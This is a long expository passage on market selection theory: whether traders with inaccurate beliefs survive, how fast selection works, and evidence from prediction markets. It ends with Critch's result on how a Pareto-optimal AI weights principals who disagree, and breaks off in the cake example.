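Caution has the opposite effect and can keep both traders in the market. With γ = 2, a trader's stakes are a geometric average of beliefs and prices, scaled to add up to one, so they lie closer to the price than the trader's beliefs do. For example, Piet and Olive both have γ = 2 and bet on a fair coin, but he puts the probability of heads at 0.4 and she puts it at 0.7. When Piet holds nearly all the wealth, Olive stakes 55.5% of hers on heads, which is closer to the truth than his 40%, and her share grows by 1.4% a toss. When Olive holds nearly all the wealth, Piet's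 share grows, so both survive.

If they can choose their saving, Olive's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. She expects the cheap heads tickets to make her rich, and with γ above one she therefore consumes more now. With a discount factor of 0.95, Piet saves 95% of his wealth and she saves only 90.6%, so her share shrinks by 3.3% a toss. Whether both survive thus depends on whether they can adjust their saving, even when each person's beliefs stay the same.

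### Overconfident traders

Traders who underestimate risk may hold more of it, and the market often pays people to hold risk. *The survival of noise traders in financial markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studies "noise traders" who misjudge how much returns vary and whose trades don't affect prices. The paper finds that these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion and, with a probability close to one, eventually hold a high share of total wealth, even though they take excessive risk and consume more.

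A standard portfolio formula shows how an investor with a wrong forecast can grow richer than one with a correct forecast. Suppose a share's return exceeds the safe rate by m on average and has variance σ². If returns arrive as many small shocks, an investor with relative risk aversion γ puts a fraction m/(γσ²) of their wealth in the share. Wealth grows fastest in the long run when that fraction is m/σ², which is what a log investor (γ = 1) chooses. If m is 4% a year and the standard deviation is 20%, the log investor puts everything in the share and a rational investor with γ = 2 puts in half. Another investor with γ = 2, who thinks the variance is half its true size, also puts in everything. Leaving aside any difference in consumption, his wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster than the rational investor's.

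Blume and Easley object that these traders don't trade with each other, since the prices come from outside the model. If noise traders came to own the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might profit from that. De Long and colleagues accept that a randomly chosen noise trader's share eventually falls, but argue that a lucky few get rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share. Blume and Easley also dispute that argument.

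Suppose each trader bets on their own coin, which has a 0.7 chance of heads, and tickets on heads and tails always cost 50p. All traders have log utility. Informed traders stake 70% of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, while traders like Ben stake 90% on heads and the rest on tails. Before consumption, expected wealth grows by 32% a toss for a trader like Ben and by 16% for an informed trader. But the typical trader like Ben loses about 7% of their wealth a toss, while the typical informed trader gains 8.6%. With infinitely many traders, average wealth follows the expected value, so traders like Ben outgrow the informed traders as a group, but with any finite number they eventually fall behind.

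Blume and Easley argue that only the finite case matters, because no economy has infinitely many traders. They are clearly right over long periods. The Bens' expected wealth comes mostly from people whose coins land heads about 95% of the time, and it would take roughly 10^91 Bens to expect one such person over 1,000 tosses. But the number of traders does matter over short periods. With a thousand traders on each side, the Bens would probably still be ahead as a group after 100 tosses.

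### Small bets

Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount has the same effect as leaning toward the price, which Dindo and Massari showed can let traders with opposed beliefs survive. Kets, Pennock and colleagues had studied this earlier in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), using a prediction market whose traders never consume, so saving plays no part. In their main simulation, an event has a true chance of 0.6, one trader puts it at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.8. When both bet the full Kelly amount, the trader at 0.8 ends up with all the wealth and the price goes to 0.8. When both bet 1% of the Kelly amount, both survive, the trader at 0.3 holds about 40% of the wealth on average, and the average price is very close to 0.6.

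Kets and colleagues got nearly the same result from traders who bet the full amount that suits a γ of 20. They proved that small bets can't help when both beliefs err in the same direction, because the more accurate trader then ends up with all the wealth. But their support for their main claim, that the average price reflects the true chance, comes mostly from simulations.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, showed that two such traders both survive exactly when each gains on the other, on average, when the other has nearly all the wealth. In the example, this holds as long as both bet less than about 85% of the Kelly amount.

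Small bets improve the accuracy of the market price less than Kets and colleagues thought. Bottazzi and Giachini repeated the simulation with a million runs and found that the average price is usually biased toward the belief with the lower relative entropy. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's confidence intervals, which were too wide to reveal the bias. The bias disappears only as bets shrink toward zero. When the true probability is 0.2, the traders' beliefs are 0.1 and 0.32, and they bet 96% of the Kelly amount, the average price is 0.319, which is further from the truth than the belief of 0.1.

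Measured by relative entropy, however, the average price is always more accurate than either trader's beliefs if both traders survive. The published version by Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) also contains this result. The margin depends on the size of the bets. Betting 1% of the Kelly amount corresponds to a γ between 75 and 120, but in a well-known experiment that Bottazzi and Giachini cite, at most 6% of subjects had a γ above 1.37. Gamblers do bet a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, and the bias is much larger at those sizes.

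They also considered a trader who adopts the previous round's price as her belief. In their calculations, she makes money as long as her bets are too small to affect the price. But if she is one of only two traders, her belief moves closer to her opponent's each round, and the price ends up at the opponent's belief, even if she knew the true probability at the start.

All these cases involve stakes that respond to prices. Bottazzi and Dindo (2010), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, studied general rules for choosing such stakes and found two reasons why the market may never settle. With two rules, wealth may grow faster under each one at the prices the other produces, as happens with Piet and Olive. Or a single rule may respond so strongly to past prices that it overshoots, even though no rival rule does better at the prices it produces. But prices still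 become accurate if somebody stakes the true probabilities.

### Growing economies

The theorem also assumes an upper limit on total consumption. If total consumption grows at a steady rate g instead, and all traders have constant relative risk aversion, Blume and Easley's index becomes, apart from a term that everyone shares,

ln β_i − I_q(p_i) − γ_i g.

A high γ now makes it harder for a trader to survive, just as impatience does. Someone who expects to be richer later, and for whom extra wealth quickly loses its value, would rather consume more today. This reflects how willing a trader is to let consumption differ between dates rather than fear of risk, because, as Blume and Easley point out, the same term would appear in an economy without uncertainty.

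Suppose a coin is fair and total consumption grows by 3% a toss. Piet believes the chance of heads is 0.4 and has log utility (γ = 1). His rival knows the coin is fair and has γ = 2. They are equally patient, so we can leave patience out of the comparison. Piet's index is then −0.020 − 0.030 = −0.050 and his rival's is −0.060, so the rival vanishes. Piet would vanish instead if growth were below about 2%, and in a shrinking economy a high γ is an advantage.

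Hongjun Yan derived an index of this kind in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), for investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. Investors with incorrect beliefs cannot survive if everyone has the same preferences, but if preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

With more general utility functions, growth can affect who survives even when traders have the same preferences. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that the hypothesis holds if either total endowments or relative risk aversion has an upper limit, and that these conditions can't be relaxed much. This agrees with Yan's result for identical preferences, since γg is then the same for everyone.

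In a conference version of the paper, Ross, Westerfield and colleagues (2009) also report that when relative risk aversion has no upper limit, a trader can survive without affecting prices in the long run, or affect them without surviving. The effect on prices depends on how much the trader's share of consumption changes, not on how large it is.

A trader with a tiny share of the wealth can still distort some prices. Suppose Ben believes a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, while the true chance is 0.7 and every other trader knows it. All have log utility, and Ben has only one ten-thousandth of the wealth left. The price of a bet on heads on the next toss is 0.70002, which is almost exactly right. But a ticket that pays if at least 90 of the next 100 tosses land heads is badly mispriced. Its true chance of paying is about 1.6 in a million, but Ben puts it at 58%, and his bets raise the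 price to about 60 in a million. His share of the wealth is tiny on average, but it would become very large in the sequences of tosses where this ticket pays.

In this market, the price of such a ticket also becomes accurate as Ben's share keeps falling. But Massari, citing a 2006 paper by Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield, says that traders who vanish can keep prices wrong forever in some economies where people consume only at a final date. This can happen if the traders are overconfident about assets that pay only in extremely unlikely events. *Market selection*, a 2017 paper by Kogan, Ross and colleagues, gives general conditions for survival and for influence on prices, with few restrictions on endowments, beliefs or utility.

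### Enough traders for somebody to be lucky

With a finite number of traders, the chance that somebody with inaccurate beliefs stays lucky forever is zero. Massari shows that this changes with a continuum of traders. In his example, an urn starts with one red and one white ball. Each period someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn before every draw, so they always know the true chance of red. Unskilled traders each have a fixed belief about that chance, and together their beliefs cover every number between 0 and 1. All traders have the same discount factor and the same γ.

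If γ is below one, the skilled traders vanish as a group. The ratio of their consumption to the unskilled group's consumption falls in proportion to t^(−(1 − γ)/(2γ)), where t is the number of draws. With γ = 1/2, the ratio falls by a factor of ten each time t rises a hundredfold.

The urn is equivalent to a coin whose chance of heads someone picked at random at the start and kept secret. The skilled traders therefore make the same forecasts as Felix, who started out treating every chance of heads as equally likely. Some unskilled trader happens to hold the right belief and gains on the skilled traders, as Nora gained on Felix. But each unskilled trader starts with an infinitesimal part of the group's wealth. With log utility, these two effects cancel and the groups keep steady shares of wealth. With γ below one, each unskilled trader also saves more, because they expect high returns in the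 histories they consider likely, and the lucky ones get rich enough to make up for the rest of the group's losses.

Limiting total consumption does not help, because an infinitesimal trader's consumption can still grow without bound relative to its initial level. Prices still become accurate, because the traders who end up rich are those whose beliefs match the proportion of red balls.

### Separating risk from time

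In the usual utility function, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary over time. In Epstein–Zin preferences, γ measures only the dislike of risk, and a second number, the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, ψ, measures how readily a person postpones consumption when saving earns a higher return. The usual function is the special case ψ = 1/γ. In general, Epstein–Zin preferences don't simply add up over time, and Massari cites papers by Jaroslav Borovička and Pietro Dindo in which selection fails under preferences of this kind.

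One can work out the consequences for a coin market with constant total consumption. Let a rich trader set the price π, and let a poor trader have beliefs p and the same discount factor. The log of the poor trader's share then grows per toss by an average of

(1/γ) × [I_q(π) − I_q(p)] + (γψ − 1) × K,

where K = ln(Σ p_s^(1/γ) π_s^(1 − 1/γ)) / (1 − γ) measures how much the poor trader disagrees with the price. K is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. (At γ = 1 it becomes the relative entropy of the price against the trader's own beliefs.)

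With ψ = 1/γ the last term disappears, and accuracy decides who survives. If γ is larger than 1/ψ, the term helps the trader with less wealth when the two disagree. Risk aversion keeps that trader's bets close to what the price implies, so they lose little from their errors, and the high returns they expect make them save more than they would under the usual utility function. Because the term helps whichever trader becomes poor, it works against either one ending up with all the wealth.

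In the example where Piet and Olive have γ = 2 and Piet is rich, Olive's share shrinks by 3.3% a toss at ψ = 0.5, the usual case. At ψ = 1, expected returns don't affect saving, and her share grows by 1.4% a toss, exactly as it did with a fixed saving rate. Her share switches from shrinking to growing at a ψ of about 0.85. Against a trader who knows that the coin is fair, it would grow only at a ψ above about 1.5.

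For small errors there is a simple rule. Suppose an accurate and an inaccurate trader have the same preferences.

| Willingness to shift consumption over time | What happens |
|---|---|
| ψ above 1/γ + 1 | Both survive |
| ψ between 1/γ − 1 and 1/γ + 1 | The accurate trader takes over |
| ψ below 1/γ − 1 | Either can take over, depending on luck and starting wealth |

The usual utility function lies exactly in the middle of the range where inaccurate traders lose their wealth, so the theorem doesn't depend on ψ being precisely 1/γ. But some values economists consider plausible fall outside that range. With γ = 10, for example, an inaccurate trader survives if ψ is above 1.1.

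Some people also avoid bets whose odds they don't know, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 paper by Scott Condie in which such traders consider a set of probabilities and judge each plan by the probability that makes it look worst. A trader who thinks the chance of heads could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8 won't bet either way at a price of 0.7. If total consumption is constant, such traders can survive alongside accurate traders by not betting, and they don't affect prices. If total consumption is risky, somebody has to bear the risk and earns a reward for it. An ambiguity-averse trader who avoids the risk falls behind, while one who bears some of it behaves like an ordinary trader with pessimistic beliefs. Either way, this trader vanishes if the truth lies inside the set and an accurate rival with ordinary preferences is present.

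### Missing markets

All the markets so far have had tickets on every state. If some tickets are missing, an accurate trader may have no way to profit from a rival's mistake. Blume and Easley give an example with only one asset, which always doubles the money that traders put into it. One trader knows this, and another always expects it to triple. Both have γ = 1/2 and the same discount factor, and a third trader supplies the asset. At this γ, people save more when they expect higher returns, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths of his. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half every period. They start with equal wealth, and after ten periods she has less than 2% of their combined wealth. If she could buy a ticket that pays only when the asset doubles, she could bet against him.

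With γ above one, pessimists gain this advantage. Suppose the only asset is a share in an orchard whose trees increase by 25% in a good year and decrease by 15% in a bad year, with equal chances. Two owners have γ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.95. The owner with accurate beliefs saves 96.9% of her wealth, while the other, who puts the chance of a bad year at 60%, saves 98.7% as a precaution. His wealth grows by about 1.9% a year relative to hers, whether the years are good or bad, because both hold the same asset. With log utility, both would save 95% and their relative wealth would stay constant.

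In cases like these the market selects for saving, and bad forecasts can increase or reduce saving. Blume and Easley also describe work by Beker and Chattopadhyay on a market with only money and one risky asset. Some trader often loses everything in that market, but beliefs don't determine which one, and it can be a trader who is accurate and patient.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that the problem is general. Each asset's price gives one equation that a trader's beliefs must satisfy. If there are as many independent assets as states, only one set of beliefs fits the trader's behaviour. If there are fewer, many sets fit, and the paper calls these *observationally equivalent*.

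For instance, suppose people can trade only a bond that pays £1 and a share that pays £1, £2 or £3 depending on the roll of a fair three-sided die. Consider a trader whose consumption is the same in all three states. If she thought the sides had chances of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 instead of one-third each, she would still expect the share to pay £2 on average and would make the same choices. Her relative entropy would be about 0.20, worse than Ben's, but she would lose no wealth as a result and would survive whenever she would have survived with correct beliefs. Someone who observes only trades and prices can't tell which beliefs she has.

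This kind of error is harmless, because the trader behaves as if she knew the truth. Coury and Sciubba also find cases where traders who are less patient than their accurate rivals survive with wrong beliefs that change prices. In a similar example, two people with log utility have incomes that both rise by 25% or both fall by 20% each year, with equal chances, and they can trade only a bond. One knows the chances and has a discount factor of 0.95. The other has a discount factor of 0.91, which makes her keener to borrow, but she also thinks that incomes have a 60% chance of falling, which makes her want to save. These effects cancel, so both value a bond that pays £1 next year at about 97p. They therefore never trade, and each keeps consuming their own income. If she learned the true chances, she would value the bond at only 93p and start borrowing, which would change the price and could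 lead to her ruin.

Limits on borrowing can protect traders even when they can otherwise bet on anything. In the complete-market theorem, traders whose share of consumption tends to zero have in effect sold their future income in the histories that occur. Suppose Ben's wages make up a tenth of all income and he isn't allowed to pledge future wages. He can lose his savings to better forecasters, but he can still live on his wages, so his share of consumption doesn't tend to zero. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) compare such limits and transaction costs with unrestricted trading to see which is better for people who disagree.

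### Costly rationality

Good forecasts may also cost money. Blume and Easley cite a 2005 paper by Emanuela Sciubba in which some traders pay for information that partly shows up in prices. The uninformed traders, who don't pay, still survive.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, builds such costs into an evolutionary model. A share x of traders follow disciplined rules and the rest rely on emotion, habits or trends. Each group grows at a rate equal to its "fitness":

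disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ_R

heuristic: c + dx − κ_N

Here a and c are baseline levels, and κ_R and κ_N are the groups' costs. In the main case, b and d are positive. Disciplined traders profit from heuristic traders' mistakes, and heuristic traders benefit from the liquidity and reasonable prices that disciplined traders provide. Each group therefore does relatively better when it is rare, and the market settles at a mixture of both if the difference in costs is moderate.

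In Zhang's numerical example, a = c = 1, b = 1 and d = 0.6. If discipline costs 0.4 more than heuristic trading, 37.5% of traders end up disciplined, compared with 62.5% if the costs are equal. Heuristic traders disappear only if discipline costs at least 0.6 less than heuristic trading. Zhang concludes that algorithmic and AI-based trading will make discipline cheaper and so reduce bounded rationality, without necessarily ending it. But if many traders use similar data and models, the groups may start to harm each other, making b + d negative. The mix of traders can then become a tipping point, and the market moves to whichever group starts above its share in that mix.

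Both groups survive because the model assumes that each benefits from the other. Costs affect the mix of the two groups, but both also survive when costs are equal. The model contains no beliefs or prices from which to derive the assumption of mutual benefit, so it is weaker evidence than the results in which traders' gains and losses follow from their bets.

| Assumption dropped | Who can survive | Why |
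|---|---|---|
| Traders choose their own saving | Traders whose stakes are close to the true chances, whatever they believe | Saving no longer offsets the effect of risk attitudes on stakes |
| Traders' bets determine prices | Overconfident traders | They earn more by bearing more risk, and nobody can exploit their effect on prices |
| Beliefs don't depend on prices | Traders who err in opposite directions and bet a small enough fraction of the Kelly amount | Each gains when the other is rich |
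| Total consumption has an upper limit | Traders with a low γ if the economy grows, or a high γ if it shrinks | They save more |
| The number of traders is finite | Lucky traders, as a group, if γ is below one | Somebody's fixed belief always turns out right |
| Utility adds up over time | Both traders, if ψ is high enough relative to 1/γ | A trader who disagrees with the price saves more |
| Each trader has a single set of probabilities | Ambiguity-averse traders, if total consumption is constant | They don't bet |
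| Markets are complete | Optimists with γ below one, pessimists with γ above one, and traders whose errors don't affect their trades | Errors can raise saving, and others can't bet against them |
| Traders can pledge all their future income | Anyone with a steady wage | They can't lose income they haven't yet received |
| Good forecasts cost nothing | Uninformed or heuristic traders | They avoid the cost and benefit from the prices that informed traders help to set |

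## How fast is selection, and has it been observed?

A trader whose share of wealth tends to zero may still be rich in a hundred years. The theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley describe the limit but don't specify how long selection takes, which can be estimated from relative entropy. For some errors about the stock market, relative entropy is so small that selection takes centuries. On a prediction market with thousands of events, selection could take months. Researchers have observed money moving from worse bettors to better ones on prediction markets, although much of it seems to go to people who trade well, regardless of their beliefs.

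### Stock returns reveal errors slowly

Suppose a share returns 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and an investor expects 9%. His error is a tenth of a standard deviation. If returns follow a normal distribution, the relative entropy is half the square of that error, or 0.005 nats a year. In a typical year, luck changes his log wealth relative to an accurate rival's by about 0.1, which is twenty times as much.

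The table gives the typical times for two equally patient log investors in a complete market.

| Error in the average return | Loss per year (nats) | Years until he has half as much as his rival | Years until the average loss matches one standard deviation of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.00125 | 550 | 1,600 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.005 | 140 | 400 |
| 4 percentage points | 0.02 | 35 | 100 |

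If the investor with the two-point error starts with half of all wealth, he still has a quarter of it after about 220 years. If both investors have γ = 3, their relative consumption takes three times as long to change by the same amount.

The last column is also roughly the time a statistician would need to reject the wrong belief at the usual 5% level. Selection is slow for the same reason that learning the average return is slow. Trading more often doesn't speed it up, because splitting the year into days divides both the error and the variance by the number of days, and the daily losses still add up to 0.005 nats over the year.

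Errors about volatility are different, because every day's return is new evidence about the size of daily moves. An investor who thinks the standard deviation is 22% when it is 20% loses about 2 nats over a year of daily bets, which leaves him with less than an eighth of the wealth of a rival who has the right figure. These losses only occur if there are assets, such as options, that let people bet on how much the price will move.

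The investors in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* are wrong about average growth, the kind of error that erodes wealth slowly. In the paper's calibrations, selection is excessively slow.

Selection is much faster when people make mistakes about many assets at once. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calibrated a model in which an investor who mistakes expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years. Earlier models with a single asset had found only modest losses. The difference makes sense because errors about separate risks add up. Losing 95% in 25 years is about 0.12 nats a year, the same growth a log investor would lose by making 24 independent errors of the two-point kind. The centuries in the table therefore apply to someone who misjudges the market as a whole, while a stock picker who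 misjudges dozens of companies could lose most of a fortune within a working life.

People may also stop disagreeing before much wealth has moved. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026) examines a calibrated model in which everyone revises their beliefs each week toward the same signal, so the gap between any two people's beliefs shrinks by about 2% a week. Newborns' beliefs about a probability are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.0004 among people who have been in the market for 5 to 20 years. From then on their relative wealth stays constant, so nearly all the inequality arises in the first few years of a life that lasts fifty years on average. Because the gaps shrink exponentially, the total that one person can lose to another is finite, unlike Felix's losses to Nora.

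### Laboratory markets

An experimenter can speed up selection by choosing a question that people get badly wrong. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, had subjects divide their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. Most subjects in the main treatment formed severely biased beliefs.

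If one security pays when switching wins and the other pays when it loses, a trader who thinks switching wins half the time loses 0.057 nats of wealth growth a round relative to an accurate trader. That is eleven times what the investor with the two-point error loses in a year. After about 40 rounds, an accurate log trader with the same saving rate would typically be ten times as rich as the biased one.

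A trader who believed the probability was one-half could still keep up with an accurate rival by saving about 6% more each round. Survival in the experiment therefore depends on both saving and beliefs, as it does in the theorems. A biased subject may have lost everything by consuming too much, or survived by saving more.

Markets can also reduce the influence of bad beliefs without taking anyone's money, if people who are wrong choose to bet less. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this with 15 well-known reasoning errors in betting markets, auctions and committees. This self-selection strongly reduced some errors and did nothing to others. Much of the difference depended on whether the people who did badly on a task were also less confident.

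This evidence concerns who stakes money, not selection over time. Self-doubt can even slow selection, since a trader who doubts himself and bets little also loses little. Where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, bad forecasters don't bet less than good ones, and only losses can reduce their influence.

### Who wins on prediction markets?

Prediction markets are a better place than stock markets to look for selection on beliefs. A bettor who puts an even-chance event at 55% loses 0.005 nats on that one event, as much as the investor with the two-point error loses in a year. Over a thousand independent events, the same error would typically leave him with less than a hundredth of an accurate rival's wealth.

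On Polymarket, the largest of these markets, users trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and anyone can see the trades of each account, or "wallet". *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million trades there and reports that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the profits. About 40% of users were in profit, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) estimates that 69% of 1.5 million wallets had lost money.

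Concentrated profits are weak evidence that the winners have more accurate beliefs, because the stakes are just as concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79% of financial participation. When stakes are that unequal, a few wallets would take most of the profits even if everyone bet at random.

The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, which covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. To separate skill from luck, the researchers compared the directions in which people traded with random ones, and classed about 3% of accounts as skilled. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44% of these stayed skilled when tested on other data. If the label reflected only luck, we would expect a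 figure closer to 3%, although the fair comparison is with equally active accounts.

In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram writes that the skilled accounts' trades predict final outcomes and that these accounts profit from other users' losses. This is probably the best field evidence that money flows to better forecasters, as Cootner argued. But skill and wealth are only loosely linked. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill. The rest may have been lucky, staked more, or earned their money as dealers.

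Other tests of persistence give weaker results. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance persists modestly, and warn that this may reflect which accounts remain in the sample. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 wallets chosen for their good records. Wallets that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week as wallets that hadn't. But this figure counts idle wallets as persistent, because they make no profit week after week. With zero-profit weeks excluded, knowing last week's result barely improved predictions of whether a wallet would make money, lowering the average squared error from 0.248 to 0.246. Always predicting a 50% chance would give an error of 0.25.

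Jia and Sun also show that a study can easily mistake luck for skill if it treats related bets as independent. Someone who backs the same party in fifty contracts on one night has mostly made one bet. In their simulations, when a test ignored such links, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders it identified as skilled had no skill. A test that allowed for the links kept that share below 1%.

### Forecasting or trading well?

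In the Kelly arithmetic, everyone trades at one price, so two traders with the same beliefs and the same saving rate do equally well, but on a real exchange one can get a better price than the other. Suppose a ticket is worth 51 cents, and other traders are offering to buy it at 49 and to sell it at 53. A buyer in a hurry pays 53 and loses 2 cents on average. A patient buyer with the same belief offers 49 and gains 2 cents on average if somebody accepts.

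Akey and colleagues found this pattern on Polymarket, where successful traders post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. Their detailed look at the largest winners suggests that inside information is unlikely to explain those traders' results. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026), which discusses a newspaper analysis based on the same research, notes that many of the big winners look like professionals who place thousands or even millions of automated bets.

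A trader who copies a good forecaster acts on the same beliefs and differs only in execution. Jia and Sun built a program that bought what successful wallets had just bought, staking about a dollar each time. It made 20 real purchases and lost about $3. In 13 of them it paid more than the wallet it was copying. A simulated version made 283 purchases and ended with a profit of 44 units, but one trade had earned 56, so the rest lost money overall. Twenty purchases are too few to show that copying fails, and the successful wallets may not have been skilled. But the higher prices alone would make a copier fall behind the wallets it copies.

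The most detailed figures come from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange that gave researchers anonymised records of its 2024 election markets. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, sorted Kalshi's users by how often they traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Profit after fees, per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|
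| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

This apparent selection was observed in only one election. Users who traded once put 73% of their money in the presidential market on Kamala Harris, and most of those bets would have paid off if she had won. Among users with more than 100 trades, those who mostly bet on one side did very well, but Crane and Strumpf say one outcome can't show whether this was skill or luck. Four-fifths of the volume in this more active group came from users who held positions on both sides. The prices they paid proved fair on average, so they didn't forecast better than the market. Their profits presumably came from well-timed trades.

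Kalshi's prices were more accurate than poll-based models in most comparisons. In the presidential race, the four betting markets without tight limits on stakes had squared errors of 0.166 to 0.185, while three poll-based models had errors of 0.241 to 0.252. These errors correspond to a chance of about 58% for Donald Trump in the markets and roughly 50% in the models. On the log measure, the markets' advantage was only about 0.15 nats on a single event. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in the seven battleground states and in 19 Senate races taken together, but those results tend to move together. In 24 thinly traded House districts, a poll-based model beat Kalshi.

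Selection within Kalshi can hardly explain this accuracy, because its election contracts had existed for only a month and 63% of the volume came in the last five days, before the presidential contract paid out. The heavy traders arrived with money they may have earned elsewhere by forecasting well, but nothing in the data shows that. Crane and Strumpf do show that a small group with a lot of money can set an accurate price while most users bet badly, much as Fama thought one wealthy specialist might.

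When an exchange limits stakes, a good forecaster can grow rich without gaining any more influence on the price, so selection could run for years and barely improve it. PredictIt, an older exchange, caps each trader's investment in a contract at $850. Its squared error in the same presidential race was 0.219, between those of the other markets and the models. One race can't establish that the limit caused the larger error.

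### New money and departures

The theorems describe a fixed group of traders who keep all their wealth in the market except what they consume. Real bettors add money from their wages, withdraw their winnings and quit. Most Kalshi users who traded only once lost money, but they chose to stop betting and may have had plenty of wealth elsewhere. A wallet's history also doesn't always show what happened to a person, since someone who empties one wallet can open another. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

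A market's rules can also help or prevent selection. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* contrasts Polymarket with traditional bookmakers, who often restrict or ban customers who keep winning. Such restrictions stop the best forecasters from building up wealth. Polymarket lets winners stay, and as more casual bettors arrive, professionals have more people to win from.

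A steady supply of newcomers can keep bad forecasters in a market forever. Suppose 2% of all wealth passes to new investors each year, as it would if investors lived fifty years on average, and half of that money goes to people who overestimate the share's return by two percentage points. Their error slows the growth of their wealth by 0.005 nats a year, so selection removes their wealth much more slowly than newcomers replace it. In the long run the mistaken investors hold about 45% of the wealth on average, though they would eventually lose almost all of it if newcomers stopped arriving.

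Day trading in Taiwan may be a real case of market selection. *Learning fast or slow* finds that day traders there lost money as a group, after fees, in each of 15 years, although individual traders did learn from their results. Losses can last that long only if new traders keep arriving or existing ones keep bringing in money from elsewhere. Because the losses include fees, the group could have lost money even if its forecasts were as good as everyone else's. A better test would follow the people who started in one year, record their forecasts as well as their trades, and separate trading profits from deposits and withdrawals.

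## What must a Pareto-optimal AI do when its principals disagree about the facts?

The proof that beliefs determine which traders survive also applies to a planner who divides goods among people who disagree, and an AI that serves several principals is in the same position. A Pareto-optimal AI must judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and must multiply each principal's priority weight by the probability that principal gave to what the AI later observed.

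*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved this for two principals, and the result extends to any number. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restated it, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added an experiment. The parties in these papers, who might be a couple buying a domestic robot or two nations developing a very powerful system, could share an AI or each get their own. Critch worries that nations that can't agree on what a shared system should do will race to build separate ones, with less time to make them safe.

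### Fixed weights for shared beliefs

The usual starting point for serving several people at once is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, set out its assumptions. Everyone, including the planner, maximises expected utility, and everyone uses the same known probabilities. If all the individuals prefer one gamble to another, so does the planner. Harsanyi showed that the planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. For two principals, this is

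U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2.

The weights never change. A household robot might give Alice's wishes a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. Later evidence would change only its estimate of how well an action serves each of them. Harsanyi considered the theorem a strong argument for utilitarianism.

Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when people disagree about probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that if people's most plausible probabilities differ even slightly, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must follow one person's preferences alone.

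Critch avoids this by requiring less of the AI. Mongin's planner must assign a single probability to every event and value an outcome equally whichever event led to it. Critch's AI only needs a Pareto-optimal policy, so it can favour Alice after some events and Bob after others.

### Betting on a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and decide who gets it. Each values getting none of the cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. Each knows the other's values and beliefs.

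The table shows what Alice and Bob each expect, based on their own probabilities, from some of the policies the robot could follow.

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split it | Split it | 20 | 20 |
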